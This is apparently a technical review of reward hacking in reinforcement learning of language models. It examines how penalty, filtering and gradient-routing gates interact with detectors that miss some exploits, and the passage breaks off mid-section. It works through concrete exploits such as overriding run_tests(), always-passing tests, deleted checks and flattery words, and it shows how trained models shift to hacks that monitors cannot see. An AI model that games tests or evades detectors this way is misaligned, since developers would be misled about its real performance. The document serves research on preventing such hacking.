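# Suppressing reward hacking without labels for the target exploits: gating the training signal on detected exploit use, and its limits

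## Reward hacking, detectors and gates

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants correct programs will reward programs that pass a set of tests, because a computer can test every attempt and no person could read them all. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning a high reward through a flaw in how the reward works, without doing the intended task.

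Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the value the developer places on an output and r̃ for the reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes outputs with high r̃ more likely while r* falls. Their survey groups exploits by what they target: surface features such as length or flattery, reasoning that reaches a checkable answer without solving the problem, the weaknesses of the judge, or the environment itself, as when a model rewrites the tests that grade it. Tampering with tests is convenient to study because the experimenter can keep an untouched copy of the tests and count how often the model cheated.

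One prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) asks for a Python program that finds the median of two sorted lists, and mentions that the grader will call a function named run_tests(). The prompt does not say that the program may define a function with that name. If the program does, its definition replaces the grader's, and the real tests never run. A program that computes the wrong median but defines a run_tests() that does nothing earns the same reward as a correct solution.

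A developer who has noticed this trick can write a rule against it, or collect examples and train a classifier on them. The trick is then a labelled exploit. An unlabelled exploit is one that the environment allows but for which the developer has no examples. The same trick can therefore be labelled in one training run and unlabelled in another, depending on which examples the developer has.

A detector (many papers say "monitor") is whatever flags answers as exploits. It may be a fixed rule, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One judge that Wong and colleagues used flagged 67% of the actual exploits in a validation set (its recall) and mistakenly flagged 3.5% of the other answers (its false-positive rate). These figures don't show whether the misses form a pattern, which matters a great deal once training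 starts. Random misses give the model nothing to learn, but if the detector has a blind spot, meaning a kind of exploit that it systematically fails to flag, the model can learn to cheat in that way.

### One training step, and where a gate acts on it

Wong and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. At each step they take 16 prompts and let the model write 16 answers to each. A program earns 3.0 for passing all the tests and a further 0.5 for compiling. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it scored than the others in its group:

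advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that three of the sixteen answers solve the median problem, one gets it wrong but redefines run_tests(), and twelve compile but fail. The first four earn 3.5 each and the other twelve earn 0.5 each. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30, so the hack and each correct solution have the same advantage, +1.73, while each failure has −0.58.

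The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and often adds a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Since one advantage covers the whole answer, the decent lines of code in a hacked program become more likely along with the lines that overwrite the tests. If all sixteen answers hack successfully, they all earn 3.5, so every advantage is zero and that group does nothing to move the model back towards solving the problem.

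A gate is a rule that changes how a sample affects training, depending on the detector's output. One kind of gate is a penalty, which lowers the sample's reward. In Wong and colleagues' standard setting, a flagged program loses 3.0, the whole correctness reward. The hack in the example then gets 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48. Every other advantage changes too, because the penalty changes the group's mean and spread. Wong and colleagues also try a graded penalty, which grows with the detector's score.

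*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder form, which discounts the reward for a detected hack. Passing the tests honestly earns a reward of 1, failing them earns 0, and a detected hack earns 1 − p, where p is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even at the largest p, a hack earns 0.25. That is less than the reward for solving the problem honestly but more than the reward for trying honestly and failing, which is the more likely result of an honest attempt at a hard problem.

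Filtering, which Wong and colleagues call screening, removes the flagged answer from the group before GRPO computes the mean and the spread. In the example, fifteen answers remain, and the reward-driven part of the update pushes the model neither toward the hack nor away from it. A penalty, by contrast, pushes the model away from what it flags.

Gradient routing controls which parameters each answer updates. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), flagged answers keep their reward but update only a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This is possible in GRPO because, once the advantages are fixed, the batch loss is a sum with one term per answer, so the developer can choose which parameters each term updates.

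All these gates require a detector that judges every answer during training and keeps working as the model's outputs change. A penalty makes the detector's verdict part of the reward, so the model also trains on the detector's mistakes. Honest programs that trigger a false alarm lose reward, and hacks written in a way that escapes the detector keep theirs. A graded penalty also requires a score whose size is meaningful. Filtering requires only a yes or no, and a false alarm removes one sample. Many false alarms do more harm, because heavy screening leaves some groups with few answers and in effect shrinks the batch, as Wong and colleagues note. Under routing, the verdict doesn't affect the reward, but a false alarm may put something useful in the parameters marked for deletion.

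None of these gates directly affects an exploit that the detector misses. Whether the gate penalizes, filters or routes flagged answers, an answer that uses a missed exploit keeps its full reward, and the model learns from it. If gating lowers the rate of an unlabelled exploit, either the detector also flags that exploit, though it wasn't built to, or the way the gate treats flagged answers makes the model less likely to cheat in other ways.

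### Two coding testbeds

Two environments recur in this research. The LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, which includes the median problem, uses medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 problems and keep 238 for testing. The model initially solves about 20% of the training problems. It answers without writing out its reasoning first. They don't prompt the model to cheat or fine-tune it on cheating beforehand, and a hack never receives more reward than a correct solution. Every ungated run on this problem set still ended in reward hacking.

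An answer counts as a reward hack only if it passes its own run_tests() and fails the real tests. Correct programs that also redefine run_tests() form a separate category, and programs that fail their own tests form another. Evaluation uses a different name for the grader's function, such as verify_answer, to check that the model has not merely learned to write "run_tests" every time.

The model found many ways to use this one loophole. Some programs left run_tests() empty. Others checked only the examples from the problem statement, printed the results instead of checking them, or contained wrong tests that agreed with a wrong solution. Whether these are one exploit or several depends on the detector. A rule that looks for a redefined run_tests() catches all of them, while a judge that reads the code for signs of cheating may well miss tests that are plausible but wrong.

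Wong and colleagues often report the share of training runs that hacked. They count a run once hacked answers outnumber correct ones or correctness falls below half its starting level. This measure differs from the hack rate, which is the share of outputs that use an exploit when one is available. Two gates can therefore have the same share of hacked runs but quite different hack rates.

Khalifa and colleagues introduced Countdown-Code, which is based on an arithmetic game. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, for example, it could write 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives the problem as two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds a function that checks the answer. The model returns both files, and the reward depends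 on whether the returned solution passes the returned test.

Ward and colleagues distinguish three ways to cheat: replacing the test with one that always passes, removing only the check that each number appears once, and changing the numbers or the target to make the problem easy. The experimenter can always work out whether the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues accordingly define reward hacking as passing the returned test without solving the original problem.

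Many models do not find these exploits unaided. Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% happened to cheat, after which several models that had not hacked before did so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation, in virtually every case by tampering with the test. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no such fine-tuning, reached about 61%, always by changing the target and leaving the test alone. A developer who had studied only one of these models would have seen many examples of one exploit and none of the other.

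Countdown-Code can be used to study unlabelled exploits only if its detector misses some of them. Khalifa and colleagues point out that every hack in this environment requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after finds them all and leaves none unlabelled. Ward and colleagues instead built a detector that flags every always-passing test and no other hack, deliberately leaving the remaining exploits unlabelled. Their model, Qwen3-8B, hacked at a rate of 4.7% after the same kind of fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning began. Tests that always pass made up 2.0 points of that, removed checks 1.6 and altered problems 0.8, so the model had at least some chance of finding each of them.

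Both environments allow exact measurement but are less realistic as a result. The cheating is overt and happens within a single answer, and the models are small by current standards. Khalifa and colleagues say their environment does not capture exploits that a model hides or spreads over a long interaction.

### The question in testable form

Researchers can train a model with a gate on a labelled exploit, A, in an environment that also allows an unlabelled exploit, B, and measure how the rate of B changes. It may fall, stay the same, or rise because the model has switched from A to B.

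The answer depends on what the gated run is compared with. Wong and colleagues compare each gated run with the model before training, an ungated run, and a run in an environment without the loophole. The ungated run can be a misleading baseline for B, because its rate of B may be low only because the model was already earning its reward through A. For example, the 7B model of Khalifa and colleagues hardly ever changed the target, probably because tampering with the test already earned it full reward. Comparison with the model before training shows whether the gated run taught the model B, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Performance on the honest task should also be compared, since a gate that stopped the model from learning anything would also keep B rare.

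"No labels" can mean three different degrees of ignorance. In the mildest, the developer has examples of A but none of B. The partial detector of Ward and colleagues fits this case exactly. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on examples of deception and flattery from other datasets, then applied to overwritten tests, also fits, though its A and B are less alike. A and B may be similar or have little in common, and there is no reason to expect the same result in both cases.

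A developer may also have only a general description of cheating. Wong and colleagues gave their judge a prompt that explains reward hacking in broad terms and describes how the grader works, without revealing that a program can replace run_tests(). The judge returns a score from 0 to 10, and they still used labelled answers from the same environment to decide which scores should count as a flag, because they found the judge hard to calibrate otherwise.

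In the strictest case, the developer has no examples of cheating and no description of it to give a judge, so they can't build an ordinary detector. They can only compare the model's behaviour with honest behaviour or use some signal from inside the model. Ward and colleagues mention a blog post that explores routing without labels, using steering vectors (directions in the model's internal activations) to set up the separate parameters.

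## What calculation and theory say about gated rewards

A penalty on detected hacks discourages hacking only if it gives hacks a lower average reward than honest attempts. For the LeetCode environment, simple arithmetic shows when this happens and how much the result depends on which hacks the detector misses.

### When hacking stops paying

Suppose that a detector is 90% accurate on hacks and on honest programs alike, and that a flag costs 3. A successful hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 nine times out of ten. By the time hacking broke out in the runs of Wong and colleagues, the model was solving about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 with probability 0.35, and loses 3 to a false alarm one time in ten:

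hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Wong and colleagues give the same two values. Their wording suggests that only correct programs lose their reward to false alarms, which would make an honest attempt worth about 1.45. The figure of 1.25 holds only if false alarms also occur on failed honest programs.

The calculation extends to any detector. Let r be its recall, f its false-positive rate, s the model's solve rate and λ the penalty. Hacking stops paying when

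λ × (r − f) > 3 × (1 − s)

If the penalty equals the correctness reward of 3, the detector's recall must exceed its false-positive rate by more than the share of honest attempts that fail, which is 65% here. A detector that is equally accurate on hacks and honest programs meets this condition when its accuracy is above 82.5%.

Accuracy alone can make a detector look sufficient when it isn't. The judge described earlier was 85.7% accurate on its validation set, but with 67.3% recall and 3.5% false positives, its gap is only 63.8 points, so hacking still slightly increases expected reward. Its low false-positive rate raised its accuracy because most of the validation answers were not hacks. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on deception and flattery had even smaller gaps, of about 12, 41 and 48 points at the three thresholds they tried.

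A larger penalty can make up for a smaller gap. A larger penalty may also be needed because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the condition applies to each problem separately. On a problem that the model never solves, a penalty of 3 removes the incentive to hack only if the detector makes no errors. With the 90%-accurate detector, any penalty above 3.75 would be enough on such a problem.

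False alarms limit this remedy, because honest attempts must also earn more than giving up. At its most lenient threshold, the deception probe flagged 88% of hacks but also 39.7% of other answers. With that false-alarm rate and a penalty of 3, an honest attempt earns about 0.36 on average, while a program that compiles, solves nothing and never triggers the probe earns 0.5. If the model can find such programs, training with this gate teaches it to write them instead of making honest attempts.

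Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a related result about adding two rewards. In their model, a policy chooses among three actions, and one reward is easier to earn than the other. If the sum treats the two rewards alike, the average GRPO update leads to the action that favours the easier reward, whatever the policy preferred at the start. They saw the same failure in language models. When they trained Qwen3-4B on correctness plus brevity, it solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Subtracting a penalty of 3 from flagged programs also amounts to adding two equal rewards, because it ranks answers exactly as giving 3 to unflagged programs would. Whether this does harm depends on whether the easiest way to avoid a flag is to attempt the problem or to write something empty.

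Filtering has no break-even point, because it never pushes the model away from a flagged hack. A missed hack keeps its reward of 3.5, and its advantage is never negative. A filter with 90% recall misses a tenth of the hacks, and each of these either pushes the model towards hacking or has no effect. Suppression has to come from honest solutions, which reach the update in greater numbers.

### Random misses and blind spots

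The figure of 0.8 applies to every hack only if the detector is equally likely to miss each one. Suppose instead that 90% of hacks use exploit A, which the detector always flags, and 10% use exploit B, which it never flags. Recall is still 90% and the average hack is still worth 0.8, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 3.5, more than any honest attempt that might fail. Increasing the penalty doesn't change B's value, because the penalty applies only to flagged hacks.

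Recall also falls as the model learns. Once a quarter of the hacks use B, recall is 75% and the average hack is worth 1.25, as much as an honest attempt. If all of them use B, recall is zero. A developer who measured recall before training would not see this drop coming, because the measurement was correct for the mixture of hacks at that time.

Wong and colleagues saw the same kind of fall in another environment, where the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. The model hacks by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of the hacks in the developers' dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The model may have moved towards hacks that the probe missed, or its hacks may have been unlike those in the dataset from the start. In the coding environment, simulated detectors with random errors did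 at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, which suggests that the pattern of misses matters as well as their number.

### What a gate does to the rest of the group

In GRPO a gate also changes the updates from answers that it never flags. Take a group of four answers: one uses A, one uses B and two are honest failures. Their rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantages depend on what happens to the flagged answer:

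| Treatment of the flagged answer | Exploit A (flagged) | Exploit B (missed) | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Filtering before normalisation | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Gradient routing | +1.00, in parameters marked for deletion | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The penalty on A lowers the group's mean, which raises B's advantage. Filtering has a similar but smaller effect. Both gates therefore strengthen the push towards an exploit that the detector misses. Gradient routing leaves B's advantage unchanged.

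B's advantage increases whichever way the standard deviation is computed. The table uses the number of answers as the divisor, as earlier examples did. Some software uses the number of answers minus one, which gives B advantages of 0.87, 1.50 and 1.15 in the first three rows. Li and colleagues also describe Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, B's advantage is 1.50 without a gate, 2.25 with a penalty and 2.00 with filtering.

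When answers in a group earn one of only two rewards, and a share p earns the higher one, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The gate therefore boosts B most when A is common and B is rare. In a group of sixteen with eight uses of A, one of B and seven failures, B has an advantage of 0.88 without a gate, 3.87 with a penalty and 2.65 with filtering.

This arithmetic does not favour B over honest work. If one of the two failures in the group of four had been a correct solution, its advantage would have equalled B's in every row, rising from 0.58 to 1.00 under a penalty and to 0.71 under filtering. A gate that removes A raises the advantage of every remaining way of earning full reward. What the model then learns depends on how B competes with solving the problem.

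### The missed exploit against the honest solution

Li, Pandey and Chen, a different group from the one that studied summed rewards, begin with an idealised version of this competition. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider training that maximises reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A known result gives the best policy for that objective:

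probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

In this ideal case, training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Li and co-authors treat training here as a filter that makes all the accepted answers more likely together.

Suppose that before training the model uses A in 10% of its answers and B in 1%, solves the problem in 20% and fails in the rest. If β is very small, ungated training ends with A at about 32%, B at 3% and correct solutions at 65%. If a gate penalizes A so that it earns no more than a failure, training ends with B at about 5% and correct solutions at 95%. The gate makes B more common, but it adds far more to the share of correct solutions, because they were twenty times as common as B before training.

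Real training takes many small steps and does not preserve these proportions. Li and colleagues show that when two answers earn equal reward and the model has separate parameters for each prompt, simple gradient training increases the lead of whichever answer is already more probable. Under those conditions, a rare B would fall further behind correct solutions. With the common optimiser Adam, however, an exploit that starts behind the correct answer can overtake it.

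Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on rewards from automatic checks such as tests.) They divide answers into correct ones, G, accepted hacks, H, and rejected ones, N. For each group, s is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and q is the share of hacks among accepted answers. With exact gradients, a fixed checker and no rejected correct answers, q grows exactly when

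(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and then learning to solve the task counteracts hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

A gate on A can therefore help against B by lowering q, even without any transfer between the two. In the example above, hacks make up 35% of rewarded answers without the gate and 5% with it. Moya and colleagues simulated different starting shares in a one-step decision problem. With a starting share of 50%, correctness declined throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 10%, it improved along with the reward. These thresholds may not apply to a language model, but they show why removing a common exploit might keep training out of the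 range where rarer ones take hold.

### When a gate has nothing to act on

The simplest way for an exploit to escape a gate is for the detector to miss it systematically. GRPO's within-group comparison creates other ways, some of which work even when the detector flags the exploit.

If the detector flags every answer in a group, a uniform penalty cancels out. Suppose all four answers redefine run_tests(), but only two of them pass their own tests. A penalty of 3 turns rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.5, 0.5, −2.5 and −2.5. The mean also falls by 3, so the advantages are still +1 and −1, and the update still reinforces the hacks that work. Filtering would avoid this by removing the whole group from the update, but it would not push the model back towards honest work.

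Graded scores avoid exact cancellation, but they can still strongly reinforce a hack when every answer in the group is a successful hack. Suppose the detector scores four such hacks at 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 and 1.00, and each loses 3 times its score. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.50. After division by the tiny standard deviation, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The hack with the lowest detector score is reinforced as strongly as B was under filtering. Some methods for combining several rewards normalise the detector's scores separately within each group, which has the same effect even before GRPO adds the scores to the task reward.

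An exploit that the detector misses must also occur during training before its reward can reinforce it. Ward and colleagues' model altered Countdown-Code problems at a rate of 0.8% before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a batch of 256 answers would contain about two examples. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would probably never appear in 400 such batches, in which case the detector's inability to recognise it would make no difference. However, rates change during training, and anything that makes the model more inclined to tamper with its environment could make a rare exploit frequent enough to be reinforced.

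A theorem about reward shaping explains why a gate has to distinguish between answers. Shaping means adding extra reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered extra rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are successive states, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other form of shaping changes the optimal policies in at least some environments. If an exploit is optimal under the original reward, it therefore remains optimal under potential-based shaping.

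When a language model writes one answer to a prompt and rewards are not discounted, the extra rewards along the answer add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the prompt. The final potential is conventionally zero, so every answer to the prompt receives the same total, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. To remove an optimal exploit, a gate must therefore change what is optimal, so its errors can also change the optimum in unwanted ways. A penalty on A lowers A's value, but a policy that always uses B still receives the maximum reward of 3.5.

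A monitor cannot distinguish B from honest work using the training record alone. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same checker, starting model and random choices. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are hacks. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so both worlds produce the same answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that reads only this record must give the same result in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one. By the same reasoning, no method restricted to the record can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers.

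This is a worst-case result, and Moya and colleagues note that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possible worlds. A judge's general description of cheating provides such knowledge, and so does a detector's training on A. Whether this knowledge helps with B depends on how B relates to what the developer already knows.

### Why discouraging one exploit might discourage another

A and B share the model's parameters, so an update that makes A less likely also affects B. To a first approximation, a small step on an answer that uses A changes the logarithm of B's probability by

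step size × advantage of A × K(A, B)

where K(A, B) measures how far the parameter changes that favour A also favour B. (It is the inner product of the two gradients.) If K is positive and a penalty makes A's advantage negative, B becomes less likely. Two exploits that both involve editing the tests might well have a positive K, while flattery and test editing might have none. Filtering gives A no update at all, so it cannot push B down in this way. It can only stop A's reward from pulling B up.

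Penalising A suppresses B only if the resulting downward push outweighs B's own reward, and that push depends on a supply of flagged samples. Suppose that an accepted answer earns 1, a failed or penalised answer earns 0, and the average is 0.3. If the model uses A in 20% of its answers and B in 1%, B's own reward pushes it up with a strength of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The penalty on A pushes B down with a strength of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, multiplied by the ratio of K to B's effect on itself. The downward push is stronger if that ratio exceeds about 0.12. If A then falls to 2% and nothing else changes, the downward push is at most 0.006 for any ratio up to 1. This is less than 0.007, so B starts to grow. A rising average reward would strengthen the penalty and weaken B's upward push, but once A disappears there is no penalty left to transfer to B. This calculation ignores the effects of all other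 answers, so it shows only how the balance can shift.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of 100 two-digit strings. The checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong string for each problem. They varied how many problems share the same accepted wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors fixed.

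Their theory predicts that a shared wrong answer becomes more likely if it earns reward on enough of the problems where the model tends to produce it, and less likely otherwise. For the answer to become more likely, the share of its probability on problems where it earns reward, weighted by how strongly the problems influence one another, must exceed the model's overall pass rate. This prediction covers only one of several influences on the wrong answer, and the others were about as large in their measurements. It also assumes the same pass rate on every problem.

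Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong string worked on only one problem and 16.0% when one string worked on all of them. The second figure varied widely between runs, and the average change was within its margin of error. When the learning rate was tripled, the hack share for the string that worked on every problem rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Results were similar for GRPO with groups of eight, where the share fell by 10 points when each string worked on one problem and rose by 66 when one string worked on all of them.

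To check that sharing the transformer across problems was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems that accepted a string then made almost no difference. The contrast between widely and narrowly accepted strings was more stable than the direction of the change. At the two highest learning rates, training with Adam amplified even the strings that worked on a single problem.

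These results concern the same wrong answer on different problems, so they do not show that discouraging exploit A discourages a different exploit B. The experiment also had no detector and no penalty. The closest case with a gated reward is a detector that catches an exploit on most prompts and misses it on a few. Rejections on the prompts where it is caught could then suppress the missed uses too. An exploit that the detector misses on every prompt would not be suppressed this way, and overwriting the tests can work on every prompt.

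Another of their experiments does resemble a gate on one exploit that leaves another in place. The starting model had learned one wrong string that worked on every problem and a separate wrong string for each problem. Li and colleagues corrected the checker to reject either the common string or all the separate ones. Each correction removed 64 errors. Final accuracy was 98.7% after rejecting the common string and 90.9% after rejecting the separate ones, and at the higher learning rate the difference grew to 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the difference. This suggests that a developer who can label only some exploits would do best to start with those that work on the most problems, though the model was very small and the experimenters had planted its errors.

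Moya and colleagues address partial labels more directly. They add a correction to training that lowers the probability of hacks identified by an audit, which checks whether an accepted answer is correct. They first remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the reward rises. They prove that hacks become less likely and correct answers more likely at that point in training if the audits cover every hack and the correction is strong enough. With labels for only some hacks, the correction still opposes hacking overall if the gradients for the labelled hacks and for all hacks point in broadly the same direction after that removal. The gradients must stay aligned as the model changes, because a correction that works at one stage can later weaken or reverse.

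The experimenters tested partial auditing on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task that requires replacing digits according to rules. The checker tests only the last two digits, and the prompt includes a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

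Catching a quarter of the hacks was enough here because the audits were random. Copying the hint was as likely to be audited as any other hack, so the audited hacks were representative of the rest. Moya and colleagues also show how to estimate the full correction from a random sample, by giving more weight to answers that were less likely to be audited. That method requires every accepted answer to have some chance of an audit. An exploit that the detector always misses has no chance, so the correction can affect it only if the model's gradients for it resemble those for the hacks that the developer has labelled.

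## Experiments in which the detector knows only some of the exploits

Under random audits, a model has no safe way to cheat because any hack may be checked. Ward and colleagues tested the opposite case, a detector that always catches one exploit and never catches the others. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how gating the training signal affects the use of unlabelled exploits.

### One exploit flagged, two missed

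They trained Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code with the partial detector described earlier, which flags every always-passing test but never flags a removed check or an altered problem. Each run lasted 200 steps, with about a thousand answers per step. They repeated the ungated and penalised runs with three random seeds each.

The model used both missed exploits from the start, at rates of 1.6% for removed checks and 0.8% for altered problems. Ward and colleagues had fine-tuned it on o4-mini's solutions so that it would try cheating more consistently during reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore gives no information about exploits that the model would have to invent.

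Without a gate, the model wrote always-passing tests in most of its answers. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the solve rate on a version of the task without the loophole fell far below the starting model's. With a penalty, always-passing tests disappeared, but the model learned to remove the check in about 26% of its answers, about sixteen times as often as before training. It still cheated less than the ungated model. Ward and colleagues found similar results at every penalty size they tried, as expected, since the penalty never applies to the missed exploit.

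This was a favourable case for transfer between exploits, because removing a check and writing an always-passing test both mean editing the same function. Discouraging one might well have discouraged the other. If it did, the effect was too weak to offset the reward for removing the check. The effect may also have been too brief, since the penalty no longer applies once the flagged exploit disappears.

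A developer watching only the detector would have thought the penalised model was free of hacks. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by a score that a developer could compute, the training reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Among the methods that don't use routing, a penalised model scored best, but its true hack rate was 28%. Removing checks improves this score because it adds to the reward and never triggers a flag. Ward and colleagues also used visible results to choose the penalty size and the learning rate, as a developer would have to. Choosing between runs this way can favour a missed exploit again, after training has already reinforced it.

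The baseline methods did better in a variant where half of the prompts stated that the tests were read-only and the environment graded only the expression on those prompts. The model could then keep learning the real task from those prompts even if it cheated on the others. In this variant, all methods reached about the same solve rate on the task without the loophole.

### Six small environments

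Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy environments. Cheating earns nothing on half of the prompts in each environment, and the model can learn to recognise those prompts. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model cheated before training and, in brackets, the share that the detector would have missed.

| Environment | Task | Exploit | What the detector misses | Hack rate before training |
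|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it more than once | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% (0.2%) |
| addition | Add two numbers | Put "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in the answer | Answers without "indeed" | 14.7% (2.8%) |
| sort | Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between entries | 4.7% (3.3%) |
| object_qa | Answer a question about an object | Same words as in addition | Answers that use only "indeed" | 8.0% (6.4%) |
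| cities_qa | Name a city's country | Same words as in addition | Answers without "indeed" | 3.7% (1.5%) |
| persona_qa | Answer a question about an object | Add flattering words | Flattery without "beautiful" | 3.0% (2.0%) |

In object_qa, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0. If the question is about colour, each different emphasis word earns another 0.1, up to 0.3. "A banana is yellow" earns 1.0, while "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. The detector flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The penalty in this environment was 10, so the answer with "actually" drops to −8.9 while the answer with "indeed" stays at 1.1.

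Without gating, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With the penalty, it consistently used "indeed" and avoided the flagged words. Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If all 32 answers in a group are correct and two contain "indeed", those two have an advantage of 3.87, the same as with a bonus of 10.

In object_qa, the form the detector misses was already the more common one before training, so the model had little to discover. In both addition and cities_qa, the detector catches "indeed" but misses the other three words, and it would have flagged most of the early hacks. The penalty failed to suppress the missed words there too, so a missed exploit can replace the flagged one even if it starts out less common.

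Filtering gave much the same result as the penalty. Under both gates, the trained models still cheated at high rates, almost entirely in ways that the detector missed. Filtering never pushes a model away from flagged answers, but the flagged forms of cheating still became less common, presumably because the missed forms kept earning reward and replaced them. In the previous section's calculation, filtering pushed the model towards a missed exploit less strongly than a penalty did. That difference need not appear in the final hack rates, because Ward and colleagues trained until the models' behaviour settled. Their reinforcement-learning experiments included filtering only in the toy environments, so there is no matching result for Qwen3-8B.

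They then made the detector less reliable on the exploits it could see. It flagged each detectable hack with a probability (recall) of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1, and the penalty stayed at 2. In object_qa, an answer with all three flagged words earns a bonus of 0.3. At a recall of 0.25, it loses 0.5 on average, so using the flagged words still lowers the expected reward. At 0.1, it loses 0.2 on average and gains 0.1 overall, the same as "indeed" earns with no risk of a penalty. Random misses therefore raise the expected reward for the exploit the detector can flag, while the reward for the exploit it can't detect stays the same. Across the six environments, the penalty left more hacking than gradient routing at every level of recall.

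Ward and colleagues trained penalised models on mixtures that included extra prompts where cheating earns nothing, to give them practice at solving tasks honestly. Hacking persisted in five of the six environments, even when these prompts made up half of the samples.

The penalty did help in a harder version of the sorting task, where the model couldn't tell which prompts rewarded copying and so tried to copy on all of them. Penalising the copies that the detector could identify made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts, and the penalised model learned to sort slightly better than the one trained with routing.

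### What the choice of environments means for the result

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and detectors in which penalties lead to undetected cheating, and they do not measure how often this happens in practice. In the toy environments, they adjusted the exploits and the detector's blind spots until ungated training settled on the form of cheating the detector flags and a penalty failed to suppress the form it misses. Penalties therefore failed in all six environments by construction. The experiments show that a gate can redirect a model to an unlabelled exploit in quite different tasks. Estimating how often this happens would require fixing a set of environments and detectors before seeing any penalised runs.

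The blind spots were also simple, each depending on a particular word or kind of edit that a model can learn to produce reliably. A language-model judge may miss hacks for less specific reasons, and Ward and colleagues did not test one in their reinforcement-learning experiments. However, Wong and colleagues found that models also evaded highly accurate probes and judges through systematic flaws, so exploitable blind spots are not limited to hand-written rules.

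### Which missed exploits a model finds

An environment may contain many unlabelled exploits, and a gated model won't necessarily learn all of them. In Countdown-Code, removing checks became common, but the total hack rate implies that the model rarely altered problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how to predict which exploit a model will learn first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward and no separate detector. An exploit here is a kind of worthless answer that the judge accepts as correct, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is right.

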